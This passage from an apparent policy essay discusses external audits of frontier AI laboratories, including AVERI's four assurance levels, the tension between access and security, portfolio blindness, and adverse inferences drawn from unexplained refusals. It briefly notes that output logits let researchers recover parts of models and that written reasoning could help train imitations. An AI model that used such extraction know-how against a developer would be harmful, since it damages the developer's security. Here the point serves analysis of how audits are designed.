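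The value of q is hard to estimate. Only faults the staff would have missed count towards it, so a vendor that repeats good internal work adds almost nothing. Nobody has published a comparison of internal and outside teams examining the same closed model separately. Such a comparison would be more useful to a laboratory than another demonstration on open models.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by the non-profit AVERI, offers a way to match exposure to the stakes. It describes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Its readiness estimates date from January 2026, and the paper stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

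| Level | Typical length | Access to the model | Estimated cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with written reasoning and output scores | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, with samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
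| AAL-4 | Continuous | Weights, training data and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they can't test. They might find that a model can write working attack code but would not detect deliberate concealment. AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff across several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can discover carelessness and selective reporting but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

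An AAL-3 audit would include extensive interpretability research, and the auditors could examine any system or decision. AAL-4 is meant to catch even a company determined to cheat, through methods such as surprise inspections and destructive tests on hardware samples. AVERI's paper suggests that countries might eventually need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither requires handing over the weights, which suggests that serious outside scrutiny can begin without white-box access. But even AAL-1 carries risk. It includes logits, the output scores from which Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several models, and written reasoning, which would help someone train an imitation.

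The levels are less useful for deciding whether a debugging vendor should get access. They measure how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions, whereas a vendor such as Goodfire needs activations because its method uses them, even if no outsider ever reads the result. The paper's contributors also include staff at Apollo, METR and Transluce, which stand to gain work if audits become routine. However, the paper proposes stricter independence rules for deeper audits, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

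### Whether security serves as an excuse

Critics can make the opposite complaint, that laboratories cite security to avoid scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to test their defences. Some mergers use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. A laboratory that says it can't safely admit six assessors should therefore explain why these methods wouldn't work.

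Control over access also lets a company influence an audit's result. AVERI's paper warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's safest product and miss a riskier one. Their findings would be correct about that product but misleading about the company. A laboratory could cause this without lying if it ruled its internal models too sensitive to share.

Even a sensible precaution can serve the company's interests. Making assessors use the laboratory's machines, for example, protects the model but may also reveal their tests to the company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an evaluation has to protect both sides. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) look for safeguards that protect evaluators as well as the developer's data during remote evaluations.

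The laboratories' best reply is that they sometimes can't explain a refusal without making an attack easier. If a monitoring system has a known weakness, for example, publicly explaining why outsiders can't test it would alert attackers. Laboratories also face a risk that most audited companies do not. Leaked financial accounts may embarrass a company, but someone who steals a model can run it on their own computers, and the laboratory can't recall it.

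These points justify withholding the weight files from most assessors, but they hardly justify withholding test results or samples of flagged behaviour. The company can also still explain a secret weakness to an independent person who has agreed to keep it confidential.

Apollo Research suggests that outside evaluators should get access that works as well as the access internal evaluators used, unless the laboratory can show that they don't need it. Because this rule concerns what evaluators can do, a laboratory could satisfy it without sharing weight files. For example, an employee might steer the model directly, while an outsider requests the same change through an interface.

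AVERI's paper proposes a penalty for unexplained refusals. Auditors would draw an "adverse inference", counting the refusal against the company, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. For instance, if a laboratory refused to show how its monitors had performed, the auditors would not accept its claim that the monitors worked. Under the proposal, an independent body could settle disputes. This is essential because a company with a genuine security reason for refusing could otherwise be penalized for protecting its model.

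Such a body would need access to sensitive information, which would make it another security risk, but it would need to see only the disputed material and the laboratory's reasons for withholding it. It could also ask whether the laboratory had offered a safer way to answer the same question. A laboratory that refuses to export activations but offers to run the assessor's probe on its own servers has a credible security argument. If it refuses both, it should have to explain what risk would remain if only the probe's score left its servers.
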